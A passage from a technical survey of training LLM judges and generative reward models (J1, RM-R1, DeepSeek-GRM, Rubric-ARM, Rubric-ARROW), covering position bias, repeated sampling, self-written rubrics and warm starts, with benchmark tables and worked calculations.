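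The pointwise and pairwise judges are about equally accurate in a single order, at 58.5% and 58.8%, but the pointwise judge is right in both orders far more often, at 53.8% against 39.1%. Most of that lead comes from how position-consistent accuracy treats uncertainty. A pairwise judge that is unsure about a pair tends to change its verdict when the order is swapped, and gets no credit. A pointwise judge that is equally unsure usually gives the two answers slightly different scores and is right about half the time. Its share of wrong answers is therefore also much higher, at 36.8% against 24.1%.

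So the pointwise judge decides more pairs, but it is no more accurate on the pairs it decides. Deciding more pairs is useful when every pair needs a verdict. If a developer can discard some pairs, the pairwise judge's flips help identify which ones. The 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge was right on 62% of the pairs where it gave the same verdict both times, while the pointwise judge was right on 59% of the pairs it didn't tie. At 70 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 75%.

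The gap in position-consistent accuracy narrows with model size. The larger pairwise judge flips its verdict on only 21.9% of pairs, and the pointwise judge's lead shrinks to 3.8 points. On JudgeBench the lead disappears, with both judges at 60.0%. Ties become more common in the larger pointwise model, rising from 9.4% to 13.7% on PPE Correctness and from 8.0% to 16.6% on JudgeBench.

In a later version of their paper, Whitehouse and colleagues trained a single 32-billion-parameter judge on both pairwise and pointwise tasks. According to *J1 Poster ICLR2026* (2026), the combined training led to higher single-order and position-consistent accuracy than training on either format alone.

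### When a consistency bonus does nothing

J1's training places both orders of a pair in the same batch, which let Whitehouse and colleagues try a stricter consistency reward that gives the judge 1 only when it picks the right response in both orders. This made the judge more consistent but not more accurate. The share of pairs where its verdict changed with the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7%, and the share it got right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%. But the share it got wrong in both orders also rose, by 3.3 points, and single-order accuracy fell by half a point.

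Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that a similar reward in their own training code had no effect. They were training judges of short stories with GRPO and sampled eight judgments for each order of a pair. Each correct judgment earned 1, plus a bonus of 1 if the majority vote was right in both orders.

Each order forms its own group in GRPO, so the correct judgments in a group either all earn 1 or all earn 2, while wrong ones always earn 0. The bonus multiplies every reward in the group by the same factor, which GRPO's normalisation cancels, and training proceeds almost exactly as it would without the bonus. Raychev and colleagues therefore don't attribute their judges' improvement to the bonus.

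Whether J1's reward has the same flaw depends on how the training program matches judgments across the two orders, which Whitehouse and colleagues don't specify. J1 samples five judgments per order. If the program matches them one to one, the third judgment in one order earns 1 only if the third judgment in the other order is also right. Two correct judgments in the same group can then earn different rewards, so the rewards don't cancel. If the program makes one check for the whole group, the correct judgments all earn 1 or all earn 0, and the reward only determines which groups the judge learns from.

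One-to-one matching seems the more natural reading, so the objection probably doesn't apply to J1. The results also suggest that it doesn't. If the reward had cancelled out, flips should have stayed near 36.8%, but they fell by eight points. That fall is too large to be chance variation in a test sample of 12,700 pairs, though a second training run might have given a somewhat different figure.

One-to-one matching would also concentrate training where position bias does its damage. Let $p$ be the judge's accuracy on a pair in one order and $q$ its accuracy in the other. With the plain correctness reward and a large group, the advantage of a correct judgment exceeds that of a wrong one by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With the consistency reward, a correct judgment earns 1 only with probability $q$. The rewards then have mean $pq$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{pq(1-pq)}$, and the average difference in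 advantage becomes $q/\sqrt{pq(1-pq)}$. Dividing the second by the first gives the change in the strength of the lesson:

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{1-pq}}$$

Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time when the better response comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second. The training signal falls to 20% of its usual strength in the first order but stays at 93% in the second, so the judge learns mainly from the order it usually gets wrong.

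Neither reward helps with the most extreme position bias, where a judge always picks the first response. All its judgments are right in one order and wrong in the other, so the rewards within each group are identical and the judge learns nothing. Pooling the ten judgments from both orders into one group would solve this, because the five right ones would have an advantage of +1 and the five wrong ones −1. *J4R*, by Xu, Zhou and colleagues, introduced a variant called Equivalent Initial State GRPO to make judges robust to position bias. Its name suggests that it similarly treats the two orders as equivalent starting points.

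Developers can also handle flips after training the judge. When Raychev and colleagues used their judges to train story-writing models, they ran each judge in both orders and discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. This doubles the computation needed for each comparison.

### Sampling the judge several times

A developer can run a judge several times on the same pair and take the most common verdict. With 32 votes, J1's overall accuracy on PPE rose from 59.8% to 61.3% at 8 billion parameters and from 69.6% to 70.4% at 70 billion. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, 16 votes raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's RewardBench score from 82.2% to 84.8% and the 32-billion-parameter judge's from 91.2% to 91.9%.

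These gains are small because voting reinforces whichever response the judge already tends to pick, so it corrects occasional errors but makes consistent ones more frequent. If each run independently picks the better response 60% of the time, a majority vote of five runs picks it 68% of the time. If each run picks it only 40% of the time, the vote picks it 32% of the time.

Judges that give scores can add them up instead. Liu and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-GRM compares two short programs that compute a number sequence. The first program contains an error and the second is correct. In one run the judge wrongly found fault with both and gave each an 8. Two more runs, with the programs in reverse order, produced these scores:

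| Run | Faulty program | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 27 |

The totals break the tie by a clear margin. A single score can take only ten values, while the sum of 32 scores can take 289, so exact ties become rare. But one extreme run can outweigh several mild ones. If three runs score two responses 7–6, 7–6 and 3–9, the first response wins the vote by two to one, but the second has the higher total, 21 to 17.

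To test the value of scores, Liu and colleagues trained a judge that gave only pairwise verdicts. They used the same starting model and method as for DeepSeek-GRM, and as much of the same data as the format allowed. Eight samples raised the pairwise judge's average over the benchmarks by 0.6 points, from 67.0 to 67.6, and DeepSeek-GRM's by 2.7 points, from 67.9 to 70.6.

Repeated sampling helped pointwise J1 even more. Averaging 32 scores per response raised its accuracy on PPE Correctness from 53.8% to 60.7% at the smaller size and from 65.0% to 74.8% at the larger, while 32 votes brought pairwise J1 to 61.9% and 73.7%. Whitehouse and colleagues give 74.8% as the average of five subject scores, but the scores they list average 77.8%, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. Either average would put the larger pointwise judge ahead of the pairwise one. Much of the improvement comes from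 breaking ties. Settling the larger judge's ties by coin toss would have raised its accuracy to about 71.9% without repeated sampling.

On PPE's human preferences, the larger pointwise judge scored 50.6% without averaging and 65.1% with it, still below the pairwise judge's 67.0%. The lower figure is probably due to many ties, since a judge can easily give two competent chat responses the same score, such as an 8.

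### Discarding poor judgments before the vote

Some judgments in a vote are plainly bad, such as the run that found fault with a correct program. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second model, called a meta reward model, to predict whether a judgment is correct. It is a scalar reward model that reads the prompt, the responses and DeepSeek-GRM's written judgment. It was trained on judgments from earlier stages of the project, each labeled by whether it ranked the best response first. DeepSeek-GRM writes 32 judgments, the meta reward model keeps the 16 it rates highest, and a program adds up the scores in those 16. In the example above, the meta reward model rated the tied judgment at −15.8 and the other two at +1.3 and +1.7, so the tied judgment would have been discarded first.

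DeepSeek-GRM's average score across the benchmarks was 67.9 with one sample, 71.0 when the scores from 32 samples were summed, and 72.8 with the filter. The one-sample score makes the gain look slightly larger than it is, because sampling adds randomness. A single run in which the judge always chose its most likely next token scored 69.9. Compared with that score, 32 samples add 1.1 points and the filter adds another 1.8.

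Some of the filter's share of the gain may come from the meta reward model acting as a judge itself, since a model that can tell whether a verdict is right must have some information about which response is better. Keeping only the judgment it scored highest out of 32 raised accuracy on PPE Correctness from 60.4% to 65.2%, higher than with 16 judgments, but lowered accuracy on RMB from 69.7% to 65.2%. Keeping 8 or 16 judgments worked better overall, probably because it combined information from both models.

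Repeated sampling can partly replace a larger model. On RewardBench, 32 samples from the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM scored 88.5%, and one run of a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4%. The smaller judge had an advantage in this comparison because Liu and colleagues lacked the resources to train the larger one with reinforcement learning. The samples can run in parallel, so the wait is not much longer, but each one still requires compute.

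### Ranking many candidates

Training a policy with GRPO, or picking the best of many drafts, requires judging a whole set of responses. A pairwise judge then needs a plan for which pairs to compare. Comparing every response with every other once takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons for $n$ responses, so doubling the number of responses roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The table shows the number of judge runs before any repeated sampling.

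| Method | Runs for $n$ responses | 8 responses | 32 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run over the whole list | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scoring each response separately | $n$ | 8 | 32 |
| Knockout tournament | $n-1$ | 7 | 31 |
| Every pair once | $n(n-1)/2$ | 28 | 496 |
| Every pair in both orders | $n(n-1)$ | 56 | 992 |

*Reward Reasoning Model* describes two ways of combining the results of matches between candidates. In the full round-robin, a program converts wins and losses into Elo ratings, as used in chess, which can serve as rewards for training. A knockout tournament pairs the candidates at random, drops the losers and repeats until one is left. It needs fewer matches but doesn't rank the other candidates, so it suits picking the best draft. Either method can decide each match by majority vote.

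The knockout tournament took less compute than Elo rating and was nearly as accurate. When the 32-billion-parameter judge chose among eight solutions to each MATH problem, the knockout winner was correct 90.0% of the time and the solution with the highest Elo rating 90.3%. With eight votes per match, these rose to 90.4% and 90.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 91.7%, because none of the eight solutions was right on the remaining problems.

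A knockout should become riskier as the number of candidates grows. With 32 candidates, the best response has to win five matches in a row, so a judge that picks it 90% of the time in each match will name it the winner only 59% of the time. This matters less in maths, where a correct solution can lose to another correct one without harm, than with essays, where every wrong verdict could matter. Pairwise verdicts, unlike separate scores, can also form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The winner of a knockout then depends on which responses meet first, while a round-robin gives all three the same record.

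To train a policy, *Reward Reasoning Model* replaced the full round-robin with four random opponents for each of eight responses. That makes 32 matches, slightly more than the 28 needed for every pair to meet once. This method saves computation only with ten or more responses. With 32 responses, it would take 128 matches instead of 496, still four times as many runs as scoring each response once.

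## Having the judge write its criteria before it decides

A judge needs a standard for what makes a response good, whether it picks a winner or gives scores. Developers can write the standard by hand, as Anthropic did in 2022 for Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises answers against a fixed list of principles. But a fixed list suits some requests badly, since a poem and an answer to a tax question need different qualities. RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM instead write a new rubric for each prompt before comparing the responses.

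### RM-R1's chain of rubrics

Chen and colleagues call their format a chain of rubrics. The instructions take the judge through four steps.

1. The judge sorts the task. Maths, code and anything that needs specialist knowledge or several steps of deduction count as reasoning. Conversation, rewriting, safety questions and general requests for help count as chat.
2. For a chat task, it writes criteria, gives each one a percentage weight and justifies its choices. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself and writes down its answer.
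3. It compares the two responses against the rubric or its own solution, quoting or summarising the passages it relies on.
4. It names the better response.

The judge writes no rubric for reasoning tasks because correctness usually outweighs everything else. It relies on its own solution instead, so if it solves the problem wrongly, it will tend to prefer a wrong response.

The weights the judge gives its criteria are only text. No program uses them to calculate a score, and the training reward depends only on the verdict. The weights therefore affect the verdict only if the judge takes account of them when it writes the comparison.

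### Two verdicts on sickle-cell disease

Chen and colleagues illustrate the format with the prompt "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". Response A is a bare list of eleven symptoms, including jaundice, vision loss, swollen hands and feet, and painful skin lesions. Response B, which the label favours, explains the disease, describes seven symptoms and recommends seeing a healthcare provider.

Two judges built from the same 14-billion-parameter model treated the question as chat and wrote these rubrics. RM-R1 was fine-tuned on stronger models' judgments (a warm start) before reinforcement learning, while the other judge had reinforcement learning only.

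| Criterion | RM-R1 | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | none |
| Relevance | none | 40% |
| Comprehensiveness | 30% | 30% |
| Clarity and organisation | 20% | 30% |
| Helpfulness | 10% | none |
| Verdict | B | A |

RM-R1 gave accuracy the largest weight because the question was medical. It judged that skin lesions and vision loss are not typical of the disease, and rated B better on all four criteria. The exact weights therefore did not affect the verdict, but including accuracy may have affected it. The other judge did not check whether the listed symptoms were right. It credited A for its wide range and criticized B's explanation of the disease as possibly unnecessary.

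The example is weaker evidence for good rubrics than it first appears. The judges disagreed even on a criterion they shared, with one finding A better organised and the other B. RM-R1's accuracy check was also partly wrong. Sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss, and swollen hands and feet, which only A lists, are a common early sign. This judgment would still have earned the full reward in training, because its verdict matches the label.

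### Self-Principled Critique Tuning

Liu and colleagues named DeepSeek-GRM's training method Self-Principled Critique Tuning. The model reads a query $x$ and responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$, writes principles $p_1,\dots,p_m$, and then writes a critique $C$ that applies them and ends in scores:

$$\{p_i\}_{i=1}^m \sim p_\theta\big(x,\{y_i\}_{i=1}^n\big), \qquad C \sim r_\theta\big(x,\{y_i\}_{i=1}^n,\{p_i\}_{i=1}^m\big)$$

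The symbol $\theta$ appears in both because one network writes the principles and the critique in a single output, so one reward can train both. GRPO gives every token of a judgment the same advantage, so when the scores match the label, the principles become more likely along with the critique. Nobody has to label the principles as good or bad. A poor rubric also gets reinforced if the verdict that follows is correct by luck, but over many pairs, criteria that tend to lead to correct verdicts should become more common.

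In one example, a student asked for an expansive review of behavioural neuroscience, explained through analogies or metaphors. DeepSeek-GRM gave 30% of the weight to the depth of the analogies, 30% to coverage of the material, and 20% each to clarity and to how engaging the answer was. It scored the two responses 8 and 9, which agreed with the label. A scalar reward model that Liu and colleagues trained from the same base model preferred the lower-scored response.

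In both RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM, the judge reads the responses before it writes the criteria, so it can focus on the points where the responses differ. It can also form a preference first and then choose criteria that support it, and rewarding the verdict does not discourage this.

### How much the criteria help

Before training DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles help ordinary models to judge. They used Chat Hard, RewardBench's category of difficult chat pairs, and IFEval, the instruction-following part of PPE. Each model judged without principles, with principles it wrote itself, and with a filtered set. For the filtered set, GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the responses four times for each pair, and Liu and colleagues kept the principles that led to scores matching the label. They later repeated the test on GPT-4o with principles written by the trained DeepSeek-GRM.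 The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | GPT-4o's, filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Its own, filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-GRM's | 78.1 | 58.3 |

Writing principles helped Gemma on Chat Hard but not on IFEval. GPT-4o didn't improve on either when it wrote its own principles, perhaps because it already applied similar standards without writing them down.

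The results with filtered principles are inflated because the filter used the labels of the test pairs. A principle that has already led to the right verdict on a pair can contain a hint about which response is better. Gemma's rise from 64.0% to 68.0% also reflects a switch from principles written by Gemma to principles written by a stronger model. Even with filtered principles, GPT-4o scored only 1.7 points higher on Chat Hard than it did without principles.

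DeepSeek-GRM's principles are better evidence, since nobody selected them using the test labels. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about two points on each test, which suggests that training had improved the criteria themselves and that another model could use them. But two points on Chat Hard is only about nine pairs. DeepSeek-GRM did slightly worse on Chat Hard with GPT-4o's filtered principles than with its own (77.0% against 78.3%), so a judge may do best with the kind of criteria it has learned to apply.

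Liu and colleagues also built a version of DeepSeek-GRM that wrote no principles. It averaged 67.5 across the benchmarks, compared with 69.9 for the full model. It scored 4.0 points lower on RewardBench and 1.6 to 1.9 points lower on each of the others. The average difference of 2.4 points is more than twice what reinforcement learning added to the fine-tuned model.

They suggest that principles also make repeated sampling more useful, because each set of principles offers another point of view, but their results barely support this. Compared with a single run that always took the most likely next token, eight samples added 0.7 points to the full judge's score and 0.5 points to the score of the judge without principles.

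Chen and colleagues measured the effect of RM-R1's prompt by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of three prompts and no warm start. With the plain prompt, the judge compares the responses and gives a verdict. With the second, it also writes a weighted rubric for every task. The third adds the sorting step, so that the judge solves reasoning problems itself. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

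| Training and prompt | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, plain prompt | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, rubrics and sorting | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |

Reinforcement learning with the plain prompt added 3.7 points. Changing the prompt to have the judge write rubrics and solve reasoning problems added another 1.3. The rubrics helped a little with chat and safety but not with reasoning, where the improvement came from having the judge solve the problem. With 358 chat pairs and 456 hard ones, each average has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the gain from either prompt change alone is not clearly larger than chance could produce.

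Another comparison within RM-R1 supports the same conclusion. The versions that start from reasoning models use a short prompt that asks for an evaluation and a verdict, with no instructions for writing a rubric. At 32 billion parameters, the short-prompt version averaged 81.5% over three benchmarks, and the version with rubrics averaged 81.2%. The short-prompt version scored 4.8 points higher on RM-Bench, which includes much maths and code, but 3.2 points lower on RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness. The starting models had very different training, so the prompt may explain only part of these differences.

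Whitehouse and colleagues compared two prompts for the 8-billion-parameter J1. The default is an instruction to think before answering. The other is an instruction to write an evaluation plan and then carry it out step by step. The planning prompt scored 2.3 points higher on JudgeBench and 1.9 higher on FollowBenchEval, but 1.6 lower on RM-Bench and 1.2 lower on PPE's human preferences. The two prompts' averages over all six test sets differ by 0.2 points.

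So a strict layout seems unnecessary, at least for J1, but this experiment doesn't settle whether criteria are necessary. Whitehouse and colleagues describe J1 as learning to outline evaluation criteria, but its default prompt explicitly asks for them, along with a detailed comparison and, where useful, a reference answer. RM-R1's run with the plain prompt comes closer to testing a judge without criteria, and it scored about one point lower.

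### Sensible criteria, badly applied

DeepSeek-GRM sometimes writes a reasonable rubric and still makes an error. In the example of the two programs that compute a number sequence, all three runs gave correctness 40% of the weight, including the one that found fault with the correct program. In two of the runs, the judge listed one set of criteria and then scored on a different set, which included usefulness and level of detail.

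Liu and colleagues describe a second case, in which a user complains that a model's "real-time" cryptocurrency prices are wrong. One response admits that it has no live data and explains where to find some. The other gives a new list of prices. DeepSeek-GRM gave its largest weight, 30%, to price accuracy. It credited the second response with accurate prices, which it could not check, but still scored the first higher, 7 to 5.

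The label favours the second response, so Liu and colleagues count this as a failure. They blame the judge's inability to check live data and, possibly, the judge's unbalanced weights. The label is questionable, since the second response probably made up its prices. Whichever response is better, the judge couldn't apply its most important criterion. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges tools such as search engines and code interpreters.

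### Training a separate rubric writer

Liu and colleagues also proposed writing the principles in advance and storing them. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided the work between two models, a rubric writer and a judge, both trained from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. In their system, Rubric-ARM, the rubric writer reads only the prompt. The judge reads the prompt, the rubric and both responses, checks the responses against each criterion, and gives a verdict.

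The rubric writer isn't given the responses, so it can't tailor its criteria to favour one of them or to target the points where they differ. In one test case, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent and mentions caring about both physical and psychological violence. One response discusses armed conflict and the other discusses thumb wars. Rubric-ARM's first criterion, marked as a hard rule, requires the response to say whether a thumb war is violent. The judge rejected the response about armed conflict for breaking this rule, whereas JudgeLRM chose that response.

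No dataset records which rubrics are good, so Xu and colleagues reward a rubric when it helps the judge reach the right verdict. They first fine-tune both models on example rubrics and judgments, then alternate between two phases.

1. They freeze the rubric writer and train the judge. The writer produces one rubric per pair, which the training program stores and reuses. The judge earns a reward for the correct verdict and another for following the required format, which includes addressing every criterion.
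2. They freeze the judge and train the rubric writer. The writer samples several rubrics for the same prompt, and the judge makes one judgment with each. GRPO then reinforces the rubrics that led to the correct verdict.

Each new round uses a fresh part of the dataset. If both models changed at once, each would have to learn while the other's behaviour kept shifting. A wrong verdict could then come from a capable judge using a bad rubric, or from a judge that had not yet learned to use a good one.

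Xu and colleagues also argue from the noise in the updates. Let $p(r)$ be the probability that the judge is right when it uses rubric $r$. Let $u_j$ and $u_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the verdict and of the rubric, which give the directions that make each more likely. With a stored rubric $\bar r$, the variance of the judge's estimated gradient is

$$p(\bar r)\big(1-p(\bar r)\big)\|u_j\|^2$$

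and for the rubric writer it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(r)(1-p(r))\|u_r\|^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r\big(p(r)\,u_r\big)$$

The first term in the writer's variance has the same form as the judge's variance and comes from the uncertainty of the verdict. The second arises because different rubrics pull the update in different directions. The writer's updates are therefore noisier, as long as its gradients are not much smaller than the judge's. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge should train first, so that it is steadier when the writer trains. The proof compares the two phases, so it doesn't show that training both models at once would fail.

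Reversing the order lowered average accuracy over ten tests from 74.8% to 72.4%. About 70% of that drop came from one test, the precise instruction-following part of RewardBench2, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. Four of the other nine scores improved, so the order may matter less than the average suggests.

Rubric-RM, a similar pair of models trained with fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, averaged 70.1% on the same tests. Rubric-ARM's further 4.7 points come from reinforcement learning on both models, and the comparison doesn't show how much of that gain is due to better rubrics and how much to a better judge. Rubric-ARM scored slightly higher than the best 32-billion-parameter RM-R1, which averaged 74.0%, but it also started from a newer model. It judged 100 samples in 34 seconds, compared with 260 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 built from an instruction-tuned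 model, because it writes a short rubric and brief checks instead of a long reasoning trace.

Rubrics from another model can help even without training. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% when it judged directly and 71.3% with rubrics from GPT-4.1 mini. Accuracy on precise instruction-following rose from 13.2% to 42.5%, but accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs fell from 89.6% to 79.6%. A rubric seems most useful when the prompt contains explicit requirements that a judge might otherwise overlook.

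### Scoring each response against the rubric

Rubric-ARM compares two responses at a time. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, adapted the design to score each response separately. The rubric writer lists $K$ criteria. For each criterion $k$, the judge decides whether the response satisfies it ($a_k=1$) or not ($a_k=0$). A program then averages these decisions by weight, dividing the total weight of the criteria met by the total weight of all the criteria:

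$$\text{score}=\frac{w_1a_1+w_2a_2+\dots+w_Ka_K}{w_1+w_2+\dots+w_K}$$

Jiang and colleagues set the weights $w_k$ in advance. Because a program does the sum, the weights have a definite effect on the score, unlike the percentages that RM-R1 writes. For the email asking a landlord to fix a tap, the criteria might be that it requests the repair (weight 3), is short (weight 1) and is polite (weight 1). A short, polite email that doesn't request the repair scores $2/5=0.4$, and one that meets all three scores 1.

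True-or-false decisions produce many ties, since two good emails will often both score 1. When GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used rubrics in this pointwise way, their accuracy averaged 42.1%, compared with 71.3% for the pairwise method. Accuracy below 50% suggests that ties counted as errors.

To reduce ties, Rubric-ARROW replaces $a_k$ with the probability the judge gives to "true" minus the probability it gives to "false". Suppose two emails clearly meet the first two criteria, but the judge is 95% sure that one is polite and 70% sure that the other is. The differences for politeness are 0.9 and 0.4, and the final scores are 0.98 and 0.88.

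Jiang and colleagues tested this on two sets of instruction-following pairs. On InfoBench, the true-or-false scores gave 312 correct verdicts, 36 wrong ones and 140 ties. With probabilities, the judge got 408 of the 488 pairs right, compared with about 382 if each tie had been settled by a coin toss. On IFBench, it got 315 of 444 pairs right with probabilities, compared with about 312 with coin tosses. The gain was small because the probabilities also overturned 21 correct verdicts. The judge's confidence therefore contained useful information on InfoBench but very little on IFBench.

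Rubric-ARROW's reward for training the judge improves on pointwise J1's, which compares the score from each run on one response with the score from a single run on the other. Rubric-ARROW compares each score with the other response's average. In the earlier example of the two emails, matching the runs one to one rewarded a score of 6 for the better email but only one of its two 8s. The worse email's scores average 6.2, so Rubric-ARROW rewards both 8s but not the 6.

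If the scores vary from run to run according to a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the better response's true average is higher by $\Delta$, a run on either response earns its reward with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1+1/n}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of runs per response and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $\Delta=\sigma$, this probability is 76% with one run and 82% with five.

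The rubric writer earns a reward when the frozen judge, using its rubric, scores the preferred response higher. Jiang and colleagues subtract a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics. Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on ten tests from 69.3% to 73.1%, or to 72.3% without the penalty. Rubric-ARM, trained from the same starting model, averaged 74.8% on the same tests, but it needs a separate run for every comparison.

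With a weighted average, several minor criteria can also outweigh the one that matters. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a question about the difference between birding and bird watching. RIFL, another rubric-based judge, used criteria such as conciseness, organisation and neutral tone. It preferred an answer that met most of these criteria, even though it had marked that answer as inaccurate. Rubric-ARROW generated a narrower rubric centred on answering the question accurately, and its judge chose the correct response.

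## Starting from copied reasoning or from reinforcement learning alone

GRPO can reinforce only the kinds of judgment that a judge already writes some of the time. Suppose a model checks a medical answer for accuracy in one judgment out of a thousand. With groups of seven samples per pair, the number RM-R1 uses, only 0.7% of groups contain an accuracy check, so training can almost never reward it. If training on examples first raises the rate to one judgment in five, 79% of groups contain one.

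In a warm start, developers fine-tune the judge on written-out judgments before reinforcement learning begins. Chen and colleagues argue for a warm start in RM-R1, partly because small models are the most likely to miss good rubrics on their own. But the examples cost money and may contain bad reasoning, and a model that already judges sensibly may not need them.

### The starting points in use

JudgeLRM and J1 skip the warm start. JudgeLRM begins as an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model and J1 as an instruction-tuned Llama model.

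The Reward Reasoning Model also skips copying example reasoning about verdicts, but it starts from Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. These models had already been trained to copy a lot of reasoning about general problems. Some versions of RM-R1 start from the same models and go straight to reinforcement learning.

The other versions of RM-R1 start from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and first copy judgments by stronger models. Chen and colleagues set aside about 12% of their pairs for this, which gave 8,700 examples and left 64,000 pairs for reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the judgments, and o3 rewrote the quarter that contradicted the label. They chose that order because Claude handled the easier pairs well and paid attention to safety, while o3 was better on hard pairs but tended to put helpfulness ahead of safety. The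 judge then learns to reproduce each trace $y$, which ends in the label, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt with its two responses and $y_{<t}$ is the trace up to token $t$. Every token has the same weight. In a trace of a thousand tokens the verdict makes up a tiny part of the loss, so the judge mostly learns how Claude and o3 write a judgment.

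The two families of RM-R1 models allow a rough comparison between preparing a judge with general reasoning and preparing it with examples of judging. At 7 billion parameters, the version that copied judgments averaged 73.9% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, and the version built on a reasoning model averaged 69.2%. The reasoning model scored much higher on RM-Bench's maths (83.9% against 67.0%) but much lower on RMB (55.1% against 66.4%). At 14 billion parameters the reasoning model led by 1.8 points overall, and at 32 billion the two were almost level. The two versions also used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

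Whitehouse and colleagues compared J1 with Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the same 800,000 examples. On RewardBench, the smaller J1 scored 85.7% and the DeepSeek model of the same size scored 73.7%. At the larger size, the scores were 93.3% and 86.9%. This is weak evidence against copying, because the DeepSeek models had copied general reasoning and had no training as judges. It does suggest that models good at general reasoning still benefit from training as judges.

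### Rejective fine-tuning and hinted sampling

DeepSeek-GRM's warm start needs no stronger model, because the judge learns from its own successes. Liu and colleagues call the method rejective fine-tuning.

1. The starting model judges each item several times.
2. A program discards every judgment whose scores don't put the best response first. For an item with a single response, the score has to equal the label.
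3. The program also discards items that the model judged correctly every time, because they are too easy.
4. The model trains on the judgments that remain, mixed with general instruction data.

This leaves out items that the model never judges correctly within its allotted tries. To cover them, Liu and colleagues added hinted sampling. They named the best response in the prompt, had the model write one judgment, and kept the judgment if its scores agreed with the hint.

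They noticed that hinted judgments sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. In the earlier problem about the number of positive divisors of 72, one response gives 12 and the other gives 6. Without a hint, the model has to count the divisors or find the faulty step. If the prompt reveals that the first response is best, the model can write that the first "applies the formula correctly" and the second "contains an error" without working anything out. That judgment still passes the filter, and a judge trained on it learns to make such claims, which are guesses in real use, when there is no hint.

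The hint also stops the filter from selecting for good reasoning. Suppose 40% of a model's judgments rest on sound reasoning and reach the right verdict 90% of the time, while the rest are right half the time by luck. Keeping only correct judgments raises the share of those with sound reasoning to $0.36/(0.36+0.30)$, or 55%. If the hint makes every verdict correct, the filter keeps everything and the share stays at 40%, or may fall because the model can reach the correct verdict without sound reasoning.

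Hinted judgments still helped. Fine-tuning on general instructions alone gave an average of 66.1 across the benchmarks. Adding only hinted judgments raised it to 67.4, only unhinted ones to 68.0, and both to 68.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may explain why the hinted judgments helped less. The general instruction data mattered more than either kind of judgment, since the average fell to 63.3 when they removed it along with both kinds.

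RM-R1's warm start carries a similar risk. When o3 rewrote a failed judgment, it was given the correct verdict, so roughly 2,200 of the 8,700 traces are explanations of a known answer. A stronger model may still work out the verdict for itself, but the procedure doesn't require it to.

Filtering has another cost, which Chen and colleagues describe in a short proof. Suppose a superficial cue, such as which answer is longer, usually points to the same response as a sound criterion, and let $D$ be the event that they disagree. Let $H$ stand for judgments that earn a high reward and $L$ for the rest. If disagreement is more common among the failures, then

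$$P(D)=P(H)\,P(D\mid H)+P(L)\,P(D\mid L) > P(D\mid H)$$

so disagreement is rarer in the filtered data than in the full set. Say 80 of 100 judgments succeed, with disagreement in 5% of the successes and 50% of the failures. Of the 14 cases of disagreement, the filter keeps 4. It throws away most of the material from which a judge could learn that the cue is unreliable. Reinforcement learning keeps the failures and pushes against them.

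### How much each stage adds

The table gives accuracy in percent, except for *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which measured agreement with a gold judge by Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is multiplied by 100 here, so 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. "Traces" means fine-tuning on written judgments.

| Judge | Before judge training | Traces only | RL-only | Traces, then RL |
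|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 32B (RewardBench) | 85.8 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B (average of benchmarks) | 66.1 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 69.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, 4B (alpha) | – | – | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, 8B (alpha) | – | – | 86.0 | 89.3 |
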